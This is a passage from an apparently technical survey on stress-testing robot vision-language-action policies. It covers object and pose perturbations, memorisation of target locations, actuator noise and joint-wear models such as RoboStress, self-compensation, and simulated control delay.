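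*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors separately: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise. The full benchmark has 10,030 task variants. It perturbs the starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, which would be roughly 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians. The layout score combines variants that move the target with variants that only add distracting objects. Several models, including $\pi_0$, coped well with the distractors but lost most of their success when the target moved, so the combined score understates the effect of displacement.

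The first five rows below come from Fei and colleagues, and the last three from *ΔWAM* (2026), which compares newer models on the same benchmark. Retention is in brackets.

| Model | LIBERO (%) | Changed robot pose (%) | Changed layout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 3.5 (5) | 28.5 (37) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 31.9 (33) | 74.2 (76) |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 6.0 (6) | 68.9 (73) |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 21.6 (25) | 68.8 (80) |
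| UniVLA | 95.2 | 46.2 (49) | 31.9 (34) |
| $\pi_0$, rerun | 91.3 | 40.8 (45) | 76.4 (84) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9 | 77.5 (80) | 85.7 (88) |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 89.7 (91) | 71.8 (73) |

The two columns rank the models differently because they test different abilities. When the starting pose changes, the target stays in place and the policy only has to reach it by a new route, whereas a displacement requires it to find a new destination. X-VLA's scores are consistent with a policy that steers well towards partly memorised locations, though the distractors could also explain its lower layout score. The policy that *ΔWAM* introduces has an even wider gap, 96.2% against 58.4%, but its seven factor scores pool to about 83% rather than the printed total of 87.8%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

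$D$ can't be calculated from these rows alone because it needs a baseline tested on the same variants. The earlier results for the lookup controller provide one, although that controller uses sensing and is therefore a stricter baseline than replay. Against this baseline, $\pi_{0.5}$ has a $D$ of 17 points for changed robot poses and 12 for rearranged objects. Over all seven factors, $D$ is −2 because the lookup controller lost nothing when the instruction or background changed. The values for single factors are rough, since those results cover only 420 variants in total.

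Newer models do much better than those of 2025. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus and 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO, the highest scores in a comparison of more than twenty models. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports 88.2% and 62.2%. The collapses that Zhou and colleagues and Fei and colleagues found are therefore specific to particular models rather than common to all VLAs. Top scores on LIBERO-Plus are now so high that the benchmark can do little to distinguish the best models.

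The LIBERO-PRO average needs more careful interpretation. Liang and colleagues left out changes of environment, which they found unstable, and averaged the four remaining types. According to *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), one type sets a new task in a scene familiar from training, one swaps the positions of objects, one rewords the instruction and one changes how the objects look. A controller that recognised each scene and replayed its usual motion could pass every reworded and restyled variant and fail all the others. If the four types count equally, it would score 50%, so little can be concluded from an average of 63.2% without the score for swapped positions. For $\pi_{0.5}$, Liang and colleagues report an average of 58.6%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, measured the same model at 31.7% with displaced objects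 and 29.6% with new tasks, over three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

### When nothing changes

A policy that keeps its score under a perturbation may be tolerating the change, or it may not be using the perturbed input. Sensor noise is the extreme case, since it does not affect the oscillators' score and $D$ can hardly rise above zero however well the candidate does. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of changes to a robot's hardware set-up, seems to contain a milder example. Two models succeeded on 74.2% and 66.4% of a group of long tasks, and adding noise to the joint readings did not change either figure. A model that used the readings and tolerated the noise would normally still gain or lose a few successes, so these models most likely take no joint readings as input.

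A tester can remove an input altogether to check whether a policy tolerates changes to it or ignores it. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, but on one group of tasks it tolerated the rewording because it ignored the words. Its success on those tasks stayed about the same when they gave it an empty instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the model tended to carry out the original task.

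Blacking out every camera image gave the opposite result, with success falling to nearly zero in all the models that Fei and colleagues tested this way. A replayed motion would have been unaffected, so these models are not just playing back a recording on a timer. The result doesn't show that they correct errors, since a black image is unlike anything in training and could produce almost any command. When only the external camera was blacked out, three models still had the wrist camera and succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. This helps explain why lighting changes, which mostly affect the external view, reduce success so little in models with a wrist camera.

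### From collapse to cause

Zhou and colleagues concluded from the failures with displaced objects that the models rely on "rote memorization of action sequences". Success could also drop this much because the policy cannot locate the object or the arm cannot reach its new position. A success rate doesn't separate these explanations, but a record of the arm's path can rule some of them out.

Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in the scene, then recorded where the grippers of six VLAs first closed. Five of the models closed almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, and $\pi_{0.5}$ also did so in most episodes, reaching the moved object in 42 of 200. Memorisation would produce this pattern, whereas blurred or confused perception would tend to scatter the closures around the scene. On another group of tasks with displaced objects,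 however, SmolVLA's gripper first closed on the right object in 88.8% of episodes, but the model never succeeded. Those failures came later in the task, so a remembered grasping position cannot explain them.

In a second test of what the models had memorised, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went to the location from the scene's original task. The three $\pi$ models mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. These models use the instruction to select a memorised location, which is more flexible than repeating one fixed motion but still fails when the object moves.

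When the arm reaches for an object's old position, the model may have failed to see the object in its new one, or it may have seen it and repeated the memorised motion anyway. In a VLA, the words of the instruction can either mark out the named object in the image, which then guides the arm, or act on the commands directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each of these routes in turn in $\pi_{0.5}$, on episodes with displaced objects. By a stricter count than before, the intact model reached the target in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So $\pi_{0.5}$ located the moved object and used that information, but the remembered destination usually overrode it. In $\pi_0$, neither intervention produced any reaches, and the model's internal attention to the object's name did not follow the object when it moved.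 Its perception of the target's location had apparently been lost in training, although its failures look the same from outside as those of $\pi_{0.5}$.

When the target was in its usual place, $\pi_{0.5}$ still reached it in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot in that case, so the conflict between them doesn't show up in the nominal score. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one while the model generated its commands. On the tasks where the model had done worst, this raised success with displaced objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining, so in many of the failed episodes the model already had the skill to complete the task at the new position.

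Success also fell as targets were moved farther. In a separate test with the original positions left empty, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved farther. $\pi_0$ reached 42.5%, 0% and 0%. A policy that only replayed a memorised motion would reach none of these targets, except those that had moved by less than the gripper's opening. Zhang and colleagues suggest that visual feedback refines a memorised motion near its end but cannot redirect it across the table.

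A policy may also miss a far target because the arm cannot reach it. Pushing the commands towards the target's true position raised the reaching rate beyond 30 cm to 81%, so most of those positions were within reach. A tester without access to a model's internals can check this in the simulator. *HELM* (2026), a study of long manipulation tasks, used the simulator's collision and reachability check to identify physically infeasible commands. Another option is to give a motion planner the object's exact position and have it attempt the task. If the planner also fails, the policy's failure is not evidence of memorisation, and the variant should be left out of the comparison.

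An episode may also fail because the arm does not follow correct commands. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a failed episode in which the hand stayed 20 to 30 cm from its target. The measured joint angles were within 0.01 to 0.06 radians of the commanded ones, a difference of at most about 3.5 degrees. The arm was largely following the policy's commands, which suggested investigating the commands themselves.

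The test software itself causes some collapses. *ELMO* (2026) notes that in LIBERO-Plus the instruction for a variant with a changed camera or starting pose can include text from the variant's file name. Unless the tester removes this text, the policy receives a garbled instruction as well as the intended change. Differences in set-up can also have a large effect on scores. Under changed robot poses, $\pi_0$ scores 6.0% in the original results and 40.8% in the rerun that *ΔWAM* lists. The lower figure alone would suggest memorisation much more strongly. Before interpreting any collapse, the tester should log the exact instruction and images the policy receives, then run the perturbation code with the perturbation size set to zero and confirm that the result matches the nominal score.

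## Testing actuator noise and mechanical error

An actuator test leaves the scene unchanged but keeps the robot from moving exactly as commanded. The tester can alter each command between the policy and the low-level controller, which takes a line or two of code. The tester can also simulate friction, loose gears and flexing inside the joints. This takes more work, but the errors then depend on what the robot is doing, as they do on a real machine.

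### Altering the commands

The table lists seven common ways to alter a command. Here $a_t$ is the policy's command and $u_t$ is the command the low-level controller receives. At every step, the simulator draws a new random number $\varepsilon_t$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Error | Formula | Possible cause | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | $u_t = a_t + \sigma\varepsilon_t$ | Electrical noise, coarse rounding of commands | The hand trembles and fumbles precise grasps |
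| Correlated noise | $u_t = a_t + \eta_t$, with $\eta_t = \rho\,\eta_{t-1} + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon_t$ | Dragging cables, slow changes in load | The hand wanders off its path for a second or two at a time |
| Constant bias | $u_t = a_t + b$ | A badly calibrated joint | The hand misses on the same side every time |
| Wrong gain | $u_t = g\,a_t$ | A weak battery, a wrong motor constant | Motions fall short if $g<1$, and overshoot or oscillate if $g>1$ |
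| Saturation | $u_t = \mathrm{clip}(a_t, -u_{\max}, u_{\max})$ | The motor's torque or speed limit | Slow motions succeed, but fast or heavily loaded ones fail |
| Rate limit | $u_t = u_{t-1} + \mathrm{clip}(a_t - u_{t-1}, -r, r)$ | Firmware that prevents sudden changes | Sharp turns become rounded, and late corrections make the arm swing |
| Dropped commands | $u_t = a_t$ with probability $1-p$, otherwise $u_{t-1}$ | Lost messages between computer and motors | The arm briefly freezes or repeats a movement |

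The square root in the correlated-noise formula keeps the typical error at $\sigma$ for any $\rho$, so a tester can make the noise vary more slowly without increasing its size. Saturation and rate limits have no effect unless a command exceeds them. A policy that sends small, gradual commands may pass such a test without reaching the limit, so the tester should record how often the limit took effect.

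The same formula can also have different effects on different kinds of command. A dropped command, like a sticky action, repeats the previous command. Repeating a joint target holds the joint still, while repeating a relative movement makes the joint move again by the same amount. Similarly, a gain of 0.8 shortens every relative movement by a fifth, but applied to joint targets it scales each angle from the joint's zero mark, which doesn't resemble any common fault. Scaling the motor torque makes more sense for policies that output joint targets.

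### Noise partly cancels, but a bias adds up

Suppose a policy sends relative movements to an arm 20 times a second, and each movement is off by about 1 mm along one axis. If nothing corrects these errors, a constant bias $b$ displaces the hand by $Nb$ after $N$ steps. Independent errors with zero mean and standard deviation $\sigma$ partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt N$. After 100 steps, or five seconds, a bias of 1 mm moves the hand 100 mm, while independent noise with $\sigma = 1$ mm typically moves it about 10 mm.

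If the policy removes a tenth of its position error at each step, the error follows $e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + \eta_t$. Under the bias, the error grows until the correction equals the new error added at each step, which happens at $1/0.1 = 10$ mm. Under independent noise, the standard deviation of the error settles at $1/\sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 2.3$ mm. The table adds correlated noise with $\rho = 0.9$.

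| Error of 1 mm per step | After 100 steps without correction | With a tenth corrected at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 10 mm | 2.3 mm |
| Correlated noise | 41 mm | 7.1 mm |
| Constant bias | 100 mm | 10 mm |

If the gripper tolerates an error of 15 mm, a replayed motion still succeeds in about 87% of attempts under independent noise. The policy with feedback succeeds almost every time, so the discrimination $D$ is only about 13 percentage points. Under a constant bias, replay always misses and the policy always succeeds, so $D$ is 100 points. A constant bias on relative commands is therefore a much better test of feedback than independent noise of the same size.

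The error accumulates this way because the commands are relative. A 1 mm bias in absolute position targets shifts the whole path by 1 mm. If the policy commands torques, a constant torque error accelerates the joint, and the displacement initially grows with the square of time.

In an early study, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) found a similar difference between noise and sustained errors. They trained policies to balance a pole on a simulated cart, using four reinforcement-learning algorithms, two of which train against an opponent that learns to disturb the policy. They then added five shapes of disturbance to the observations, the commands or the pole itself: white noise (independent at each time step), a sustained step, a two-step impulse, and repeating sawtooth and triangle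 waves.

Step disturbances reduced the return far more than white noise did. Brief impulses applied to the commands and the pole reduced it as much as steps did, because a sharp push could topple the pole before the policy recovered. The researchers had expected impulses to be easier to handle than steps. The algorithms designed for robustness had no consistent advantage over PPO, which kept nearly its full return under a constant force of up to 5 newtons on the cart.

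Training with white noise hardly helped. Policies trained without it usually scored highest, even in noisy tests. Randomising the dimensions and masses of the cart and pole helped more. Under combined observation and command noise, PPO's average error fell from 2.5 to 0.35 with the widest randomisation, although a few very bad runs probably inflated the 2.5.

### Command noise and vision-language-action models

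*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) tested VLAs on LIBERO with five kinds of command error. The model $\pi_0$ succeeded in 96.0% of unperturbed episodes. Its success rate fell to 63.5% with uniform noise, 52.7% with random flips, 51.7% with sudden spikes, 31.4% with Gaussian noise and 23.0% with a constant bias. OpenVLA did worse with Gaussian noise (7.4%) than with the bias (11.8%). These rankings also depend on the size chosen for each error, so they don't establish that one kind is always the hardest.

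Guo and colleagues concluded that vision-language-action models are less robust to command errors than to disturbances in images, instructions or surroundings. Glossop and colleagues had found the opposite for the cart-pole, where policies tolerated disturbed commands best. Guo and colleagues suggest training as an explanation. A policy trained on a fixed set of demonstrations has seen few examples of recovering from errors, so one small error can take it into unfamiliar situations where it makes larger ones. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, lets a policy make mistakes during training and learn from them.

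The choice of units may also contribute. Guo and colleagues express each noise level as a percentage of the largest value allowed for that kind of input or output. *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full command of 1 on LIBERO requests a hand movement of 5 cm. Noise of 0.1, which Guo and colleagues count as 5%, could therefore displace the hand by 5 mm at every step, whereas a 5% change in a pixel's brightness is barely visible. A claim that one entry point for noise is more fragile than another depends on how the tester equates millimetres of movement with changes in brightness.

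Results at the same nominal noise level can be hard to compare across papers. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 52.4% of episodes at a noise level of 0.05 and in none at 0.1. A different paper also called *RobustVLA*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports that $\pi_0$ still succeeded in 77.5% of LIBERO episodes with Gaussian noise of 0.1, and in 18.4% at 0.3. The two experiments must differ in how they scale the noise or in some other part of the set-up. Reporting the error in millimetres or degrees per step, at the point where it enters the controller, would remove much of this ambiguity.

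Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the return that a policy loses to Gaussian command noise. Part of the bound is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt d$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value of a command and $d is the number of values. Since $\sigma\sqrt d$ is roughly the length of one noise vector, the bound depends on the size of the errors but not on whether they cancel over time.

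To make $\pi_0$ more robust, Guo and colleagues trained it on disturbed inputs and on the small command errors that most increased its training loss. Success rose from 23.0% to 42.3% under constant bias, but only from 31.4% to 36.0% under Gaussian noise. On a real arm, they also disturbed the motors' calibration and interfered with the serial connection that carries the commands. The unprotected policies had succeeded in every unperturbed trial, but with these faults they often failed to grasp a bowl and sometimes knocked it over.

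### Simulating the joints in RoboStress

Lee and colleagues point out that real mechanical errors depend on the arm's position and recent motion, whereas noise added to commands usually does not. They also note that real errors begin at individual joints, and that their effect on the hand depends on the arm's pose. A 1° error at a shoulder joint 80 cm from the hand moves the hand by 14 mm, while the same error at a wrist joint 10 cm from the fingertips moves the fingertips by less than 2 mm.

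RoboStress, their simulation benchmark, adds four kinds of joint error to a seven-joint arm performing the LIBERO tasks. The policy commands a hand movement every 50 ms, and the simulator divides this interval into 25 substeps. At each substep:

1. The low-level controller calculates a torque for every joint.
2. RoboStress adds torques for friction and gravity-compensation error, then limits the total to what the motor can deliver.
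3. It shifts the joint positions to represent backlash and compliance.
4. The physics engine calculates the resulting motion.

The camera images and joint readings come from the resulting state, without added sensor noise, so the policy can observe the errors' effects and correct for them.

Friction follows the Stribeck law, which engineers use because a joint that is barely moving resists more than one that is moving steadily:

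$$\tau_{\text{fric}} = -\operatorname{sgn}(\dot q)\left[F_c + (F_s - F_c)\,e^{-(\dot q/v_s)^2}\right] - c\,\dot q.$$

Here $\dot q$ is the joint's speed, $F_s$ the friction near standstill and $F_c$ the lower friction during motion. The speed $v_s$ sets how quickly friction falls from $F_s$ to $F_c$, and the last term is the lubricant's drag. With the benchmark's nominal values for the joints near the base, friction is about 3.5 newton-metres (Nm) when the joint barely moves. It falls to 2.7 Nm at 0.15 radians per second and 2.3 Nm at 0.45, then rises to 2.5 Nm at 1 radian per second. A small correction just before a grasp needs little torque, and friction can absorb most of it. The law gives no friction at exactly zero speed, although real static friction holds a resting joint in place.

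Gravity-compensation error arises because a controller holds the arm up using estimates of its weight, which are never exact and leave out any object of unknown weight in the gripper. To simulate this, RoboStress adds a fixed fraction of the calculated gravity torque at each joint, nominally 5% to 10%. The error depends on the arm's pose but not on the path it took to get there.

Compliance is the flexing of a joint under load. RoboStress models it as a spring with some mass and damping:

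$$M\ddot\eta + D\dot\eta + K\eta = -\tau_{\text{load}}.$$

A joint with the nominal stiffness of 6,000 Nm per radian bends by 0.19° under a steady load of 20 Nm. At a fifth of that stiffness, it bends by almost 1°. If the load is applied suddenly, the joint first overshoots its final deflection by about 5%.

### A joint with backlash reverses direction

Backlash is the play between gear teeth. When a motor reverses, it has to cross the gap before it can push the link, the section of arm that the joint moves, the other way. If the gap extends a distance $B$ to either side of centre, the link angle $q^l$ follows the motor angle $q^m$ by this rule:

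$$q^l_t = \begin{cases} q^m_t - B & \text{if } q^m_t - q^l_{t-1} > B,\\ q^m_t + B & \text{if } q^m_t - q^l_{t-1} < -B,\\ q^l_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the most severe RoboStress setting, $B$ is about 0.75° for the four joints nearest the base. Suppose the motor turns one of these joints up to 10° and then back down. The link is at 8° before the first row.

| Motor angle | Link angle | Link minus motor | What happens |
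|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0° | 8.25° | −0.75° | The motor pushes the link upward |
| 10.0° | 9.25° | −0.75° | The motor is still pushing |
| 9.5° | 9.25° | −0.25° | The motor has reversed and is crossing the gap |
| 9.0° | 9.25° | +0.25° | The link still has not moved |
| 8.5° | 9.25° | +0.75° | The gear teeth touch on the other side |
| 8.0° | 8.75° | +0.75° | The link moves downward |

After reversing, the motor turns 1.5° before the link begins to move back. For a hand half a metre from the joint, that is 13 mm of lost travel. The motor passes 9.0° twice, with the link at 8.25° the first time and 9.25° the second. A fixed bias cannot reproduce both positions because the error depends on the motor's direction of travel.

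### Seven scenarios and their results

RoboStress combines the four errors into seven scenarios. The table gives success rates for the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ as released, after further training with Gaussian command noise, and with an adaptation method that Lee and colleagues call self-compensation. Each rate is an average over 2,400 episodes across LIBERO's 40 tasks.

| Scenario | What gets worse | $\pi_{0.5}$ (%) | Trained with noise (%) | Self-compensating (%) |
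|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | All four error models switched off | 97.0 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Heavy payload | Gravity error ×4 and stiffness ÷5 while holding an object | 44.1 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Warming, friction | Friction rises from ×1.5 to ×2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| Warming, backlash | Backlash rises from ×5 to ×15 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Aged transmission | Friction ×2 and backlash ×15 in all joints | 33.2 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
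| Aged joints, all | The same, with stiffness ÷5 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 38.6 |
| Aged joints, shoulder | The same, in the three joints nearest the base | 43.9 | 46.4 | 51.2 |
| Aged joint, elbow | The same, in the fourth joint only | 55.6 | 54.0 | 62.3 |
| Average of the seven | | 49.1 | 51.0 | 56.6 |

The added wear accounts for only part of the fall from 97.0% to an average of 49.1%, because the clean condition switches off every error model, while each scenario keeps the unlisted errors at their nominal strength. A run with all four errors at nominal strength would show how much success an ordinary arm loses. That loss is probably no more than about 14 points, because $\pi_{0.5}$ still reaches 83.4% when only the backlash is worse than nominal. The results also come from the highest of the benchmark's five severity levels. With the mildest version of the heavy payload, the self-compensating policy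 succeeded in 84.3% of episodes, compared with 56.8% at the highest level.

Lee and colleagues also tested each of the four errors alone, at full strength, on the older model $\pi_0$. Gravity-compensation error reduced success to 21.1% and friction reduced it to 36.8%, compared with 68.0% for backlash and 74.1% for compliance. At least in these settings, a tester with time to model only one or two errors should start with gravity-compensation error and friction.

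Training with Gaussian noise raised the average for $\pi_{0.5}$ by only 1.9 points and lowered it for $\pi_0$ from 41.7% to 39.8%. The training method of Guo and colleagues had a similarly small effect. Independent noise largely cancels out over an episode, so it probably gives a policy little practice in correcting persistent errors. Noise training gained 6.5 points in two of the scenarios with wear in every joint but lost 2 points with the heavy payload.

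Average execution error poorly predicts how often a policy fails. Lee and colleagues measured the difference between commanded and executed movement as a percentage of the commanded movement. For $\pi_0$, this error averaged 38.7% with the aged transmission and 46.1% with rising backlash, but the policy succeeded in only 26.8% of episodes with the aged transmission and 75.5% with rising backlash. When and where an error occurs probably matters more than its average size, since an error in free space does less harm than one during a grasp.

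### Comparing the joint model with a real payload

To test whether the simulated errors resemble real ones, Lee and colleagues replayed a pick-and-place motion three times on a real arm with 1 kg of weights in the bowl it was carrying. They measured how far the hand strayed from the path it took in an unloaded replay, then adjusted the heavy-payload model to match. They then replayed the task in simulation from ten starting layouts, using either this model or Gaussian command noise at the scale Guo and colleagues used.

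The joint model reproduced the rise in error after the arm picked up the bowl, and its overall error curve was closer to the real one than the Gaussian curve was. The comparison is biased towards the joint model because the researchers fitted it to those same measurements but didn't fit the Gaussian noise. Even so, changing the strength of the Gaussian noise wouldn't make the errors begin when the gripper closes on the bowl. A fairer test would use the fitted model to predict the errors for a different weight or motion.

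### Adapting the policy to its own machine

Self-compensation uses the difference between commanded and executed movement as a training signal. If the policy commands 10 mm and the hand moves 7 mm, the difference is −3 mm, and subtracting it from the command gives a new training target of 13 mm. The method stores recent examples and occasionally updates a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the model's size. It requires no rewards or information about what caused the error.

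Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler correction, in which they kept $\pi_0$ fixed and subtracted the average error of one action chunk from the commands in the next. Success fell from 41.7% to 23.6%, while self-compensation reached 44.2%. The error in one chunk is often a poor predictor of the error in the next, especially if the arm changes direction in between. An updated policy can learn different corrections for different situations.

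The gains were much larger on two physical arms of the same model, one new and one used for a year. The table shows success over four tasks with 25 episodes each.

| Arm and model | Fine-tuned policy (%) | With the training of Guo and colleagues (%) | Self-compensating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 43 | 52 | 76 |
| New arm, $\pi_0$ | 40 | 47 | 72 |
| Year-old arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 43 | 50 | 74 |
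| Year-old arm, $\pi_0$ | 38 | 49 | 71 |

A year of use made little difference, so wear can't explain most of the failures. Ordinary motor lag may explain more. On the real arms, the method compares each joint target with the angle measured one control step later, about 33 ms. Even a healthy joint may need longer than that to reach its target. If so, the policy would learn to compensate for motor lag, which is useful but different from compensating for worn gears.

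An engineer might also correct the error in the control layer below the policy. On one task with the new arm, Lee and colleagues added a disturbance observer, a standard control method that estimates the error from joint readings and adjusts the targets. It raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 48% to 56%, while self-compensation reached 84%. Their observer took about half a second to respond and could correct each joint by at most 3°, so a faster one might have done better.

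### Choosing a policy from unperturbed trials

Engineers often train several versions of a policy and keep the one with the highest nominal score. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tested whether that version also copes best with imperfect actuators. For the simulated two-legged robot Walker2d, they trained policies with four different penalties on abrupt changes in commands and saved each at four points during training. Several selection rules then chose among these candidates, using three unperturbed episodes from each. The researchers ran the chosen policies in new episodes with lag and noise:

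$$v_t = (1-\alpha)\,a_t + \alpha\,v_{t-1} + \sigma\varepsilon_t, \qquad u_t = \mathrm{clip}(v_t, -1, 1).$$

The tests used $\alpha$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, each with and without noise of $\sigma = 0.02$. This perturbation is mild, since the average lag is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is only a quarter of a control step even at $\alpha = 0.2$.

| How the policy was chosen | Mean reward per step | Episodes completed (%) |
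|---|---|---|
| Highest unperturbed reward | 4.005 | 80.0 |
| Random choice among good candidates | 4.286 | 90.9 |
| Lowest spectral entropy | 4.480 | 97.5 |
| Smallest changes between commands | 2.999 | 47.5 |
| Best reward in the perturbed trials | 4.671 | 100.0 |

Choosing the candidate with the highest nominal reward was worse than choosing at random among those that reached at least 90% of that reward and completed at least two of their three episodes. The top score may have come from a gait closely fitted to perfect motors. The best predictor was spectral entropy, which measures how widely the variation in command size spreads across frequencies and is low for a regular rhythm. Command smoothness was a bad predictor, even though smooth commands might seem better suited to slow motors.

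Spectral entropy may not predict robustness elsewhere, because these results come from one task and four training runs, and it was the best of several rules that the researchers compared. Testers have little need to rely on it in simulation, because the perturbed trials took only about 45 seconds of computing, compared with 5.5 seconds for the unperturbed ones.

### Wrong signs, scales and channels

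Some apparent actuator failures are software errors. The program that passes commands to the robot may reverse the sign of a channel, swap two channels, or treat a relative movement as an absolute position. In *ActionShift*, Attri introduced such errors into four simulated tasks without signalling them to the trained policies. Success rates fell from up to 100% of episodes to less than 1%.

A reversed sign can cause this collapse even in a policy that uses feedback. When the policy correctly detects an error to the left, it moves the hand further left and the error grows. A replayed motion fails as well, and $D$ is close to zero, so the collapse does not show that the policies had memorised a motion. Networks designed to infer the fault from ordinary movements failed completely. A method that first made a few small test movements and compared the results with a list of nine possible conventions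 restored success on a cube-picking task to 98.7%. Before any actuator test, a tester can make the same check by hand by commanding each channel separately and confirming the direction and distance of the movement.

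## Testing delay

When a motor acts on a command, the observation behind that command is out of date, because delivering the camera image, running the network and sending the command to the motor all take time. During this delay, a tipping body tips further and an object on a conveyor belt moves along. A delay test lengthens the delay and measures how well the policy still performs.

### Five kinds of delay and how to inject them

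| Fault | What changes | How to inject it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing delay | The policy receives an old observation | Keep a timestamped history of observations and hand over an older one |
| Command delay | The motors receive an old command | Pass the commands through a buffer that holds the last $d$ of them |
| Inference time | New commands are missing while the network computes | Advance the physics by the computing time before releasing the commands |
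| Jitter | The delay differs from message to message | Draw each delay from measured values |
| Changed control rate | Each command lasts longer or shorter | Change the number of physics substeps per command |

In a timestamped history, the simulator stores each observation with its capture time $t_j$ and a delay $\delta_j$. At time $t$ the policy receives the newest observation for which $t_j + \delta_j \le t$. A constant $\delta_j$ produces a fixed sensing delay, and a random one produces jitter. Each sensor needs its own history, because joint readings usually arrive much sooner than camera images. Delaying all sensors equally gives the policy old but consistent observations, whereas delaying only the camera makes the image show a moving arm in a different place from the joint readings.

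For a policy without memory, constant sensing and command delays add up. Three steps of sensing delay and two of command delay produce the same motion as five steps of either, so testing the two separately is redundant unless some sensors have longer delays than others. The distinction matters for a replayed motion, because sensing delay doesn't affect it, while command delay makes it start late.

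Lowering the control rate increases delay. Each command lasts a full step, so it acts half a step late on average, which is 10 ms at 50 commands a second and 20 ms at 25. The delay added by a three-command buffer also grows from 60 to 120 ms, so a tester who changes the rate should resize the buffer to keep that delay constant in milliseconds. Relative movements also need rescaling, or the arm will travel at half its original speed.

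Inference time should cover the whole path from camera to command. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports timings for a mobile robot whose VLA ran on a nearby workstation. The model took 97 ms, communication 21 ms, image resizing 11 ms and everything else 10 ms. Timing the model alone would have missed 30% of the total.

Rounding can also hide a delay. With control steps of 50 ms, an inference time of 15 ms counts as zero steps in *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which defines delay by rounding down. *FoveaWAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would count it as one step, rounding up because the robot can switch commands only at the next step. Reports should therefore give the delay in milliseconds and the control rate as well as the number of steps.

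### Simulators that pause while the policy computes

The usual mistake in delay testing is to pause the simulation during inference, so that a network that takes half a second to compute appears to respond instantly. Yin and colleagues give the example of a block sliding down a ramp at 0.9 m/s. A real block would travel 18 cm during 200 ms of computation, but the block in the paused simulation stays where it was when the camera image was taken.

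The program itself may still pause, provided the simulated clock catches up:

1. Save the observation and run the network with the physics stopped.
2. Advance the physics by the inference time measured on the intended hardware. Meanwhile, the robot holds still or carries out commands left over from the previous chunk.
3. Release the new commands.

*Reflex* (2026) describes this procedure for robots that wait and for robots that keep moving. The object must also move during the waiting steps, as it does in the tests of *Same Path, Less Time* (2026). Otherwise the test penalises the robot for lost time without making its observation out of date.

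To measure the effect of pausing, Yin and colleagues built OnTimeBench, a set of 14 simulated tasks with moving objects, and ran 11 policies or versions of policies on the same scenes with and without pauses. Nine of the 11 ranked differently in the two conditions. The clearest comparison is between two copies of one policy, OpenWAM-α, which differ only in how efficiently the software runs them. The table gives the time within which 95% of each copy's queries finished, and each copy's success rates.

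| OpenWAM-α | Time to first command (ms) | World paused (%) | World moving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised software | 152 | 58.7 | 46.1 |
| Unoptimised software | 466 | 58.4 | 15.8 |

However, pausing the world does not accurately measure zero-delay performance for every policy. One competitor, PUMA, scored 53.1% with the world paused and 61.4% with it moving, although delay should not help. In the paused runs, the policies replan at every step and carry out only one command from each chunk, which may not suit PUMA. To isolate delay, a tester should keep the execution horizon the same in both runs.

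### How much delay a loop can absorb

A short calculation gives the delay at which a linear feedback loop becomes unstable. If an engineer cuts the loop open and feeds in a sine wave, the wave comes back with some lag and, usually, a different amplitude. At the crossover frequency $\omega_c$, the amplitude is unchanged. If the lag at that frequency reaches 180°, the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the wrong direction, which keeps the oscillation going. The phase margin $\varphi_m$ is the extra lag at that frequency that would bring the total to 180°.

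A pure delay of $\tau$ seconds leaves the size of the wave unchanged but adds a lag of $\omega_c\tau$ radians. It uses up the phase margin when $\omega_c\tau = \varphi_m$, so the delay margin is

$$\tau_m = \frac{\varphi_m}{\omega_c}.$$

With a phase margin of 45° (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, the delay margin is $0.785/10 = 0.0785$ s, or about 79 ms. At 50 commands a second, the loop tolerates three extra steps of delay (60 ms) and becomes unstable at the fourth (80 ms). Near the limit, it oscillates at about 10 radians per second, or once every 0.63 seconds. The 79 ms is in addition to any delay already present when the engineer measured the phase margin.

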